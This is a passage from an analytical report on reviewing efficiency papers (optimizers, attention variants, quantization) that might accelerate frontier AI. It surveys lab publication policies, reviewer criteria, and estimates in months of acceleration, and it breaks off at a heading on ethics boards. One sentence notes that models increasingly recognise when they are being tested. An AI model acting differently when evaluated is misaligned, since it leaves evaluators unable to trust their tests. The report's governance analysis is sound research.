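Reviewers also had trouble explaining their objections. Breit's committee consisted of physicists, and most authors could guess why uranium was sensitive in 1940. But the members of the cryptography study group had no security clearance, and the House Committee on Government Operations complained that they had accepted the NSA's account of the danger on faith. Davida's order came with no explanation and turned out to be the result of an error. Weingarten's refusal to accept reviews without reasons was sensible, because authors cannot correct a mistake in an argument they aren't shown.

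A reviewer of efficiency research would usually have no state secrets to protect, and could tell an author openly that a gain seemed to grow with model size. But the best-informed objection might come from someone at a frontier developer who knew that a similar method had already worked in a very large run. To explain the objection, that reviewer would have to reveal the company's secret and confirm the method's value. Even if the reviewer gave no reasons, an author who had thought the paper routine would learn that somebody considered it important. An appeal panel like the cryptographers' could hear the reasons in private, but only if frontier developers gave it their unpublished results, which they would have little incentive to do.

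## How do AI laboratories decide what to publish, and could they review for this risk?

Frontier developers already check their researchers' papers before publication, mostly to protect trade secrets and the company's image. A few organisations have also held work back because it might speed up AI development. A laboratory could use parts of their procedures to review whether efficiency papers might accelerate frontier AI.

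### Competition and reputation at Google

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report, which drew on seven current and former researchers. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the laboratory releasing the Transformer paper today.

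These scientists gave reasons to do with business and image. Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini models look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that it also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers on other companies' vulnerabilities to avoid seeming hostile. The reported reasons did not include the risk that a paper might bring dangerous systems sooner, although the embargo would cover an efficiency method used in Gemini.

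DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) quotes the head of a Norwegian start-up who doubted that Google would now release a system like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as readily as before.

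DeepMind may also have lost staff because of the rules. One researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish was a "career killer". Nolan cites estimates from the data company Zeki that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Zeki's founder links the decline partly to the tighter rules. But current and former employees also described large cash offers from competitors, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public, so it is not known how many people left because of the rules.

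Google had added a different kind of review five years earlier. In December 2020, Dave and Dastin of Reuters described a check for "sensitive topics" in addition to the usual check for trade secrets. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race. The list had dozens of topics, including the oil industry, China and any study of bias in Google's own services.

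In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A draft paper on content recommendation systems warned that they could promote disinformation, while the published version said they could promote accurate information. A manager had told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about another paper. Google declined to comment on the Reuters story, but Jeff Dean, then a senior vice president, said that month that the company was working to improve its review process because too many checks could become cumbersome.

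Google has also claimed to assess research for potential abuse before sharing it. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes a company statement that this assessment weighs benefits against harms and considers how unusual the work is and what could reduce the risk. One company's approval process can thus serve commercial, reputational and safety purposes, and an author asked to cut a paragraph may not know which purpose prompted the request.

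### OpenAI after GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". Some researchers supported the decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that others thought it was futile or a way to generate publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had trained and released a model of the same size.

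OpenAI was worried about how people would use the model, not about how much sooner better models would arrive. It withheld the trained parameters but published a paper on how the model worked. Staged release works for parameters because a small model lacks the abilities of a large one. It works poorly for an efficiency method because the first stage would reveal the method, and any well-equipped reader could then test it at a larger scale.

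Even before GPT-2, OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", as Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported. In 2023 the company left GPT-4's size, training compute and training method out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety.

Competition alone would explain much of this secrecy. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study of 317 private AI companies that had each been worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40 per cent of citations in the study, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The count excludes blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies often announce their work. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher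 at the University of Arkansas, told the outlet that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the Transformer, but nobody pays it for the design.

### Rules meant to avoid speeding up AI

Anthropic has come closest to a public rule on publishing work that could speed up frontier AI. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defines capabilities research as work that makes AI systems generally better, and explicitly includes making language models more efficient. The company generally does not publish such work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, used it first for safety research, and released it once the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed.

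An Anthropic employee said in an online discussion of the document that the company treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and has a formal procedure for difficult cases. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe to publish. Outsiders therefore know that a review similar to the one proposed here exists, but not how often it stops a paper or what would lead the company to release one.

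In the same discussion, a reader gave an example of why such a review cannot cover only projects labelled as capabilities work. Stanford researchers had designed Hyena, a network meant to process long texts with much less training compute than a Transformer. They credited published research on how Transformers work internally, a subject that Anthropic studies for safety reasons and does publish on.

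The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further in November 2018. Its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced research that would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a particular benefit for safety. This reverses the burden of proof in ordinary review, where an author may publish unless a reviewer finds a reason to object. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment would at least generate data on what happens when an organisation adopts such a policy. MIRI has since turned mainly to policy and public communication. Its recent publications, such as the analysis of catch-up progress, measure AI development and do not offer new training methods, so they are poor evidence of how the rule would work in a laboratory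 that builds large models.

Conjecture, an AI start-up in London, set out the most detailed procedure in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. The policy covers information that speeds up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. The company expected some of its safety projects to produce such information by accident. Staff mark every project as secret, private or public. They may share secret projects only with selected individuals and private ones only with selected groups.

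Under Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, each restricted project also has a document listing who knows about it, and one appointed coordinator has access to all of these documents. Before a private project becomes public, every member must agree, and they must consult trusted people outside the company and persuade a strong majority of them. The policy is still on Conjecture's website, but it is unclear how closely staff follow it today. A single coordinator may suit only a small company. Google, by contrast, had more than 1,000 research projects in a year, according to Dean.

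### DeepSeek and other open developers

DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes technical reports that describe the design, optimizer and number formats of its models in enough detail for competitors to try the same techniques. It also draws on other developers' reports.

DeepSeek has a strong reason to look for efficient methods because it is short of chips. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but that Huawei could supply only 16,000. *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the Transformer article that reported the comments, adds that OpenAI planned to run its automated research assistant on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. When a company short of chips publishes a more efficient method, a competitor with many more chips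 can use it in a larger run.

A review at DeepSeek could therefore slow progress at the frontier more than the same review at a company that already keeps its methods private. But DeepSeek is unlikely to volunteer, because its models trail the leading ones, which gives its managers less reason to think that their papers determine how fast AI advances. Stopping publication would also weaken an exchange of methods that benefits the company.

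### Adding a review to the approval chain

A laboratory with an approval process like Google's could review for frontier acceleration without a new department. The form that starts a project could include a question about whether the work is meant to reduce, or could plausibly reduce, the compute needed to train or run a large model. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risk at this stage, though they recognise that this is difficult for very general methods. Teams that train language models would answer yes for most projects if they were honest, so a yes should only put the project on a list to look at again when results arrive and before anyone sends a draft outside the company.

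Suppose a researcher on that list tests a new optimizer and finds a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1 in a small model and 1.3 in one ten times larger. The increase with model size is a reason to read the work closely, using criteria that the laboratory would have to set in advance.

The reviewer should understand large training runs but should not belong to the product team, whose managers benefit from both secrecy and good publicity. Lawyers and public relations staff, who advised on sensitive topics at Google, could protect the company but could not judge whether an optimizer's gain would keep growing. Conjecture's coordinator is a better model. Someone with access to every restricted project might also notice that two modest methods work unusually well together. A company of Google's size would need several such reviewers and a way for them to compare cases.

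If the reviewer wants to delay the optimizer paper, she should write down why, for how long, and what would change her mind. The form should record commercial and reputational objections under separate headings. The product team could still delay the paper to protect a product such as Gemini, but it would have to give that as the reason. The authors would see the reasons and could answer them, for example by showing that the gain disappears in an even larger model. The delay should have an end date, because otherwise it can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

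An outside member would read the written reasons and a sample of the papers that the reviewer had passed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its policy for managing risks from its most capable models, already provides for external review of the company's risk reports and covers how reviewers are selected, when they work and what access they have. A laboratory could extend such an arrangement to research papers.

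The outside member's contract would determine how much they could achieve. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since someone who reads every withheld paper could greatly harm the company. But if the company can veto anything the outside member wants to publish, the public learns only what the company would have announced anyway. The contract could protect technical details and still let the member state, without permission, whether the laboratory followed its procedure and how often the two disagreed.

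Each year the laboratory would publish how many papers it had reviewed, released unchanged, delayed, shortened or withheld, and the kinds of reasons for those decisions. Outsiders could then judge the review's effect, which they could not do with the American panel on enhanced pathogens. The counts would reveal little about any one method, though a small laboratory might need to combine several years so that competitors would not notice a single withheld paper.

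The procedure has to be quick for ordinary papers. If every small efficiency gain required a lengthy review, researchers would describe their projects as something else or look for another employer. A laboratory could promise an answer within two weeks and let researchers publish if they hear nothing by then, with a longer review only for the few results whose gains seem to grow with scale.

### Telling a safety decision from a business one

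Commercial secrecy already keeps many efficiency methods out of journals. If a company withheld the optimizer paper, outsiders could not tell whether it did so because it thought publication was dangerous or because it wanted to protect its market share. Whittlestone and Ovadya anticipated this problem in 2019 and wanted established procedures so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding details about GPT-4, and they are hard to separate afterwards because both may have been sincere and either would have been enough.

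Written reasons help only if staff give them honestly. A company might record a business decision as a safety decision because it sounds better. Cases where the two motives lead to different decisions would be more informative. The product team might want to publish a new optimizer to attract recruits, while the safety reviewer wants to delay it. Or the product team might want to withhold an unflattering comparison with a competitor that the safety reviewer considers harmless. The laboratory could publish the number of papers that its business side cleared and the safety reviewer then delayed. If that number stayed at zero for years, the safety review would have held back no papers beyond those withheld for commercial reasons.

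At the most secretive companies, a safety review would probably hold back almost no additional papers, since few valuable training methods get past the commercial check. The additional papers would mainly be ones the business no longer cared about, such as a paper on a method that the company had replaced with a better one but that competitors still lacked. A safety review would also matter when commercial protection ran out. DeepMind's embargo ends after six months regardless of how a method performs at scale, while a safety reviewer might want to release a harmless paper immediately and hold one on a powerful method for a year.

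In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said that commercial pressure had reduced open sharing, which he called a shame but understandable. Albergotti lists this retreat from open research among the things slowing AI down, and Hassabis said a slower pace might be good. The motive for secrecy matters even to someone who only wants slower progress, because a company that keeps secrets for profit will publish when publishing becomes profitable, as it might if the company wanted outside developers to build on its models. A safety rule would be useful at that point, but outsiders would have reason to expect the company to follow it only if the company had a record of decisions that went against its commercial interests.

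### A withheld method can still go into the next model

A laboratory that withholds a method can still use it. Anthropic acknowledges this in the document where it explains why it does not publish capabilities research, saying that the research improves the models it studies. In the optimizer example, a leading developer could train its next model as if it had 30 per cent more compute, even if no one else read the paper.

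How much withholding a method slows the frontier depends on who found it. If the leading developer found it, withholding it delays competitors but not the leader's own next model. If a laboratory well behind the leader found it, keeping it private could delay the frontier, at least until the leader discovered it too. Reviewing only what laboratories publish is therefore least effective at the leading laboratory, the one that advocates of slowing AI worry about most.

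Commenters in *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, drew a similar distinction. One ranked a laboratory's options from best to worst by how much they speed up AI: not building a system, building it in complete secrecy, building something that competitors learn about, and demonstrating it publicly or releasing it in full. Another added that a clever trick may stay hidden for a while even after competitors learn what it achieved.

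Frequent moves between employers make complete secrecy hard to maintain. According to Zeki's figures, 60 per cent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, who invented multi-query attention and later helped lead Gemini, moved to OpenAI in June. People at leading laboratories have told Albergotti that staff move so quickly that secrecy hardly affects progress, and companies might as well publish. Hassabis's remarks suggest that he disagrees, and neither side has measured the effect. If the employees are right, other frontier developers learn withheld methods by hiring, while universities go without them.

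Laboratories may also keep more of their work internal. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while a fifth expected public release. Twenty people are too few for a forecast, but some of them gave the plausible reason that a company could use such models to speed up its own research. An unpublished method that made such a model cheaper to run would let the company run more copies of it, which could look for further methods of this kind.

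To slow the frontier, the laboratory would have to review the use of a method as well as its publication. The reviewer could ask the laboratory to leave the optimizer out of its largest training run until safety tests for the resulting model were ready, or could allow its use only to save money. With a 1.3-fold efficiency gain, the laboratory could cut the planned training compute by about 23 per cent and still get an equally good model. This would work only if it did not use the saved compute to train another large model, so the limit would have to cover all its training. Either condition would put the laboratory at a disadvantage against competitors that accepted no such limit, and a laboratory seems unlikely to adopt one alone.

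Outsiders would also struggle to check that the company kept its promise. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that outside authorities review papers from high-risk organisations, and suggests that independent evaluators test models for unexplained jumps in capability. It acknowledges that researchers still cannot predict well how training inputs affect a model's capabilities, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators could not detect an advantage of 1.3 among the far larger differences that Mertens and colleagues found between models from the same developer. To confirm that the optimizer was not used in the largest run, the outside member would have to inspect that run's code and settings, which a frontier developer has even more reason to guard than an unpublished paper.

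## What would a reviewer need to find out, and what could the reviewer decide?

Reviewers of efficiency papers will need criteria that authors can read in advance, because authors cannot gather evidence for questions they do not know about. Researchers have proposed several risk checklists and scoring schemes for AI papers, but most concern misuse.

### What existing checklists ask

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) lists eight questions for researchers who work on language software. Four ask whether anyone could use the work for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. The checklist defines dual use as malicious reuse, so it doesn't cover a lawful company that uses a published optimizer to train a better model. Efficiency researchers could therefore answer every question honestly without mentioning that their work might speed up frontier AI development.

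The risk sheet in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) comes closer. On it, authors name a way their work hastens general capabilities and say whether the work helps research towards any of several general goals, including efficiency and scalability. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the sheet for papers meant to reduce the risks of AI. The answer to the second question would be yes for every efficiency paper, so the sheet could help sort papers by subject but not by importance.

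One of their completed examples does address importance. It concerns a paper on moral behaviour in text-based games, whose authors modified a software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. The sheet mentions this but leaves the efficiency box empty, on the grounds that other tools already gave similar speed-ups. That argument is reasonable, but the sheet does not require evidence for it, such as the names of those tools and how much faster they were.

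The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed a numerical risk score for papers. A conference would list the risks an AI model could pose and weight each one by how dangerous its consequences could be. Each reviewer would rate the likelihood of each risk from 0 to 5, multiply the ratings by the weights and add up the results. If the average across reviewers exceeded a threshold, the conference could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or publish it under stricter conditions.

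Averaging works badly when only one reviewer knows about large training runs. Suppose frontier acceleration has a weight of 4 and the threshold is 12. Two reviewers without that knowledge rate the likelihood at 1 and 2, while a third, who has trained very large models, rates it at 5. Their scores are 4, 8 and 20, so the average is 10.7 and the paper passes. The conference could fix this by letting one high rating trigger a closer look.

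A rating also omits the reviewer's reasons. A reviewer might choose 1 because the gain is small, because it shrinks in larger models, or because every frontier developer already has the method. An author would need different evidence to answer each point, so it is better to ask about them separately.

### How large is the gain?

An author can usually supply a compute-equivalent gain, but the figure depends on how well the author tuned the older method's training settings. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, took a recipe that many optimizer papers use as their baseline and changed only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. A model with 100 million parameters then trained up to twice as fast. They list ten recent optimizers with claimed gains of 1.4 to 3 over AdamW. When they tuned AdamW and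 ten alternatives with equal care, none of the alternatives had a gain above about 1.4.

Small errors matter because a model's loss, the prediction error that training reduces, falls very slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2 per cent change in loss can mean a 40 per cent change in estimated compute. A reviewer should therefore ask how the author tuned both methods and whether the comparison uses finished training runs. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse late in a run, so a comparison made halfway through may favour the one that finishes behind.

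The author should also report training time. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, FlashAttention brought no compute-equivalent gain but cut training time from 484 minutes to 320. That saving would matter to developers, who pay for chips by the hour. A basic test takes little time, since the unmodified models trained in less than two hours at the smaller size and about eight at the larger. Most of the computing time goes into repeating such runs until both methods have good settings.

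### Does the gain grow with scale?

A constant gain saves the same share of compute in every run, while a gain that grows with scale is worth most to the developers with the largest budgets. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) expresses the difference with the formula L ∝ N^−α, in which the loss L falls as a power of the model's size N. A new method may lower the loss by a constant factor at every size, or it may raise the exponent α, so that its advantage grows with model size.

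Ramani and Jain measured α in a simplified mathematical model and got 0.16 with a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 with a stand-in for Muon. The simplified model has none of the layers or attention of a real language model, so these figures do not predict savings in practice. Testing this directly would mean training real language models of several sizes with both optimizers, which exceeded the researchers' budget.

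Experiments with real models have given conflicting results on whether the gain shrinks as models grow. Wen and colleagues found that the best optimizers of Muon's type were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in models with about 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. Qiu and colleagues covered almost the same range of sizes and found a steady gain of nearly 1.4 times. They think poor settings explain the mixed results, because larger models need different settings and the gain vanished quickly when they scaled the settings wrongly. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated the settings for their largest models from smaller ones. They describe a full check of the extrapolation only for AdamW, so Muon may have been at a disadvantage.

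Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to their results and used them to predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. A reviewer who relied on that prediction would have concluded that Muon was of no use to frontier developers, although Moonshot AI had already trained Kimi K2 with a variant of it. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) has since reported that Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW in large-scale training. Developers may also like Muon because it uses less memory, so its popularity does not prove that it still saves compute at larger scales. Still, developers' adoption of Muon was a better guide here than a curve fitted to small models.

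Tests at two similar model sizes reveal little about the effect of size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found almost the same ranking of optimizers at 210 million parameters as at 124 million. The amount of training text per parameter has a separate effect. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Muon did best with up to four times the standard amount of text, but SOAP and another optimizer overtook it at eight times. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) warns that plotting a gain against total compute combines the effects of model size and amount of data. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) therefore recommends a grid of tests that varies both.

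A modest grid might have three model sizes spanning a factor of ten, each trained on two amounts of text. Testing the old and new methods in all six settings takes twelve final runs, plus tuning runs. Some universities could do this, since Wen and colleagues used hardware equivalent to about 12 H100 chips.

Their largest runs trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 193 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one such run takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 1,000 hours, or $3,000 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Tuning could multiply that cost several times. This is a lot to ask of a doctoral student whose method will probably be unimportant, so a reviewer should require the full grid only when cheaper tests give a reason for it, and the organisation that wants the review should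 pay.

### Do frontier developers have it, and how soon would others find it?

An author can search the technical reports of open developers for the method or a similar one, which takes a few days. If the method is already there, publishing the paper adds little. If it isn't, closed developers may still have it. The reviewer could ask people who work for those developers, but asking might reveal the idea.

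A reviewer would also find it hard to predict whether developers would adopt a method they lack. Shampoo, an optimizer published in 2018, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at once, as Muon does. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody has yet adopted Shampoo at frontier scale. A reviewer who predicted in 2018 that this would happen would have been right about Shampoo but would have missed its influence. Qiu and colleagues explain that removing the running averages from Shampoo leaves the basic update that Muon uses. An author can't supply good evidence about what others will build on a paper years later, so estimates of the paper's effect will tend to leave out that later work.

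To help the reviewer estimate rediscovery time, the author could describe how the idea arose, how many attempts failed and who else works on the problem. This would take an afternoon to write, and the estimate would be rough at best. An idea that came from a routine search through many settings will probably turn up elsewhere soon. The field also seems crowded. The ten optimizers on Wen and colleagues' list come from papers dated 2024 and 2025, and their benchmark appeared in the same month as *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which addresses much the same question.

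Authors who want to publish have a reason to exaggerate how close other groups are to the same method, since delaying it achieves little if others are about to release it. A reviewer could check their account against recent preprints. But the reviewer would miss work that other groups have not yet made public, and so would tend to overestimate how long others would take to rediscover the method.

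### Who else benefits, and what would a delay cost?

The same grid of tests shows who benefits. If a method helps small models but its advantage shrinks as models grow, publishing it mainly helps people with small budgets, which is a good reason to publish quickly. For methods that make finished models cheaper to run, the author can measure speed and memory on the cheapest device that can run the model, and this test costs little more than the device.

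Some efficiency papers have direct safety value, such as those that make adversarial training cheaper. Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool by training it on deliberately misleading inputs. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that its expense discourages developers from using it, and that cheaper versions could make the safety benefits worth the cost. An author who claims such a benefit can measure it by running both adversarial and ordinary training, with and without the new method. If the method cut the cost of adversarial training by 60 per cent and the cost of ordinary training by 5 per cent, delaying the paper would probably do more harm than good.

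### From a gain to months

Someone who wants more time to prepare for dangerous AI systems will want to know by how many months publishing a paper would shorten that time. The following calculation gives a rough answer, using illustrative inputs that do not describe any real method.

Suppose a method cuts the compute needed for a frontier training run by 20 per cent. The developer then needs 0.8 times as much compute for the same result, so the compute-equivalent gain is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If algorithms in general improve threefold each year, ordinary progress would bring the same gain in

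12 × ln 1.25 / ln 3 ≈ 2.4 months.

Frontier developers may already have the method, or they may never adopt it. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they lack it and would adopt it, the expected effect of publication is 0.3 × 2.4 months, or about 0.7 months. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of progress, including both ends of the range that Epoch AI's Ho considers likely.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Progress equal to a gain of 1.25 | Expected effect at a 30 per cent chance |
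|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.9 months | 1.2 months |
| 3× | 2.4 months | 0.7 months |
| 10× | 1.2 months | 0.35 months |
| 50× | 0.7 months | 0.2 months |

If the field improves efficiency tenfold a year, the expected effect is about eleven days. A single paper matters less when the field moves faster, because general progress makes up the difference sooner.

Rediscovery limits the effect further. If another group would release the same method in four months anyway, publishing it today brings any capability forward by four months at most, and the lead disappears once that group publishes. This limit matters most for large gains. A gain of 3 equals a full year of progress at the threefold rate, but publication would still speed up the frontier by at most four months. The effect could last longer if a developer used its temporary lead to speed up its own research.

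The calculation probably overstates how much earlier a dangerous system would arrive, because developers also use more compute each year. If training runs grew fourfold a year while algorithms improved threefold, the combined increase would be twelvefold. A gain of 1.25 would then bring a given level of performance forward by 1.1 months instead of 2.4. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out later methods that build on the published one, as Muon built on Shampoo.

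### Two invented papers

Suppose a university department finishes two papers. One describes a way to store a trained model of 3 billion parameters with 4 bits per parameter instead of 16. This reduces the space the parameters take up from 6 gigabytes to 1.5, so the model runs on an ordinary phone. The other paper introduces an optimizer with gains over AdamW of 1.10, 1.15 and 1.20 in training runs of 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations.

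| Question | 4-bit quantization for phones | New optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the gain? | None in training, but a quarter of the memory in use | 1.10 to 1.20 in training |
| Does it grow with scale? | Unknown above 3 billion parameters | Apparently, over a hundredfold range of compute |
| Do frontier developers have it? | Probably something similar | No sign of it in open reports |
| How soon would others find it? | Within months | Perhaps within a year |
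| Who else benefits? | Phone users and small software companies | Mainly developers with large budgets |
| What would a delay cost? | Access for people who cannot pay for a large model | Savings of about 10 per cent for small users |

The reviewer could clear the quantization paper for publication in an afternoon. A useful check would be whether the method also makes very large models cheaper to run, because cheaper inference allows longer reasoning. The authors can compress a large open model without retraining it, so this test would need little compute. Even if the method works on such models, it may add little to the 4-bit format DeepSeek already uses.

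If the optimizer's gain kept rising by 0.05 with every tenfold increase in compute, it would reach 1.5 in a run of 10²⁶ operations, a million times larger than any the authors tried. The gain might also level off at 1.2 or disappear. At the threefold rate of progress, a gain of 1.5 equals 4.4 months of progress and a gain of 1.2 equals 2 months. If the reviewer gives the continued rise a 20 per cent chance and the other two outcomes 40 per cent each, the average is 1.7 months, or about half a month after allowing for the same 30 per cent chance that developers lack the method and adopt it. This estimate is probably a little low, since developers are more likely to adopt a method that works well at scale.

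But the trend may not be real. By Qiu and colleagues' rule, the step from 1.10 to 1.15 corresponds to a change of only about 0.2 per cent in loss, and Wen and colleagues treated settings whose losses differed by about that much as almost equally good. The authors may have tuned the new optimizer slightly better in the larger runs. Before delaying the paper, the reviewer should ask them to tune AdamW again at 10²⁰ operations. If the trend is still there, they could add a pair of runs at 10²¹ operations, which would take about 700 chip-hours each under the earlier assumptions.

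### Finding ten important papers among 10,000

A reviewer could not examine every paper this closely, so a quick screen would have to come first. Suppose 10,000 efficiency papers arrive in a year and 10 of them would noticeably speed up frontier AI development. Suppose also that the screen catches 80 per cent of these important papers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 8 important papers and about 500 unimportant ones. Fewer than 2 in every 100 flagged papers would be important, and the screen would miss 2 important papers.

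False alarms outnumber correct detections because there are 999 unimportant papers for every important one. If every flagged paper waited three months for a decision, the unimportant ones would be delayed by about 1,500 months in total, or nearly 190 months for each important paper the screen caught. The 80 per cent detection rate is also optimistic. Any screen based only on training compute would have missed multi-query attention, for example.

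A second reader could examine only the 508 flagged papers. With the same error rates, this reader would pass on about 31, of which 6 would be important. That is about one in five, a much higher share than among the flagged papers, but the two readers together would have missed about 4 of the 10 important papers. This estimate assumes that the readers' mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the same tests of small models, they will tend to miss the same important papers and raise the same false alarms.

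The Montreal AI Ethics Institute advises publishers to track false positives and adjust the process as they go. Tracking them would be slow for efficiency papers, because a reviewer can confirm a false positive only by releasing the paper and waiting to see whether frontier developers use the method. Papers the screen wrongly cleared are easier to study. Each year the reviewer could list the methods in new technical reports from open developers and look up how the screen had rated the original papers.

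### Publish, cut, delay, share or withhold

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, argues that researchers can choose between several degrees of openness. His scale runs from the idea alone through a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a ready-made product. With each step, other people need less skill to use the work. Hagendorff was mainly concerned with applications such as fake videos and manipulation, where many potential abusers lack expertise. Frontier developers already have that expertise, so most of these steps make little difference to them.

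He also uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "idea hazard" for cases where the idea alone is dangerous because someone else may carry it out. Many efficiency methods fit this description. For example, "all attention heads can share one record" almost fully describes multi-query attention, and a competent engineer could write the code from that sentence.

For such a method, omitting the code delays a frontier developer by days. Students and small companies would lose more time, so this option can widen the gap that publication might have narrowed. Omitting the code works better when much of the method's value lies in the engineering. According to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, using SOAP at frontier scale still requires better software for dividing its matrix calculations among many chips. A team that had written such software could publish the mathematics and keep the program private, though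 a frontier developer could have its own engineers write an equivalent.

Authors could also leave out the settings. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that this might work well, because an optimizer with badly scaled settings can look useless in larger models. But readers would draw a false conclusion, and other scientists could not check the paper's claims. A frontier developer with experience in tuning might find the right settings anyway.

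Leaving out the large-scale results seems more honest, provided the authors say they have done so. The invented optimizer paper could report only the gain of 1.10 at 10¹⁸ operations, which would look unremarkable among the many optimizers claimed to have larger gains. But an attentive reader would infer from a note about missing results that the authors had found something interesting. Conference reviewers who see only a small gain might also reject the paper, so the authors would need some other way to get credit for the full work.

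A delay keeps the idea private for a fixed time and then releases everything. In the optimizer example, a six-month delay would postpone frontier developers' use of the method by at most six months, and by less if someone else found it sooner. The expected benefit during the delay would be about half a month of slower progress. Small developers would wait the full six months for a saving of about 10 per cent. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much someone values the extra half-month, but this paper is a better candidate for delay than most because small developers would lose little.

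Sharing a paper with selected readers would let university researchers use the method while frontier developers waited, but each reader adds a chance of a leak. If each of 20 readers had a 1 per cent chance of passing the idea on in any month, the chance of at least one leak within six months would be about 70 per cent. This option is therefore better suited to a small group that needs to check the result, such as two experts repeating the largest runs, than to a whole research community.

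Withholding a paper indefinitely protects the idea only until someone else finds it or a colleague mentions it, and the authors lose their claim to it in the meantime. They may also ignore the decision and publish elsewhere. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute considers such a "black market" unlikely because careers depend on respected venues, but that is less reassuring in AI, where authors can post papers online. The institute also wants publishers to keep a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each decision. For an idea hazard, even a paper's title could reveal too much, so a reviewer would have to publish only totals until the method became known.

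When the idea is the hazard, only delaying the paper or withholding it completely keeps the idea from frontier developers. Neither helps once the authors have presented the paper at a workshop.

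## How could universities, funders and conferences run a review?

A company can hold back a paper because it employs the authors and owns their results, but a professor can normally post a manuscript online without asking anyone. A review outside companies would have to rely on the influence that universities have over their staff, funders have over researchers who need money, and conferences have over authors who want a respected place to publish.

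### Ethics boards for human subjects

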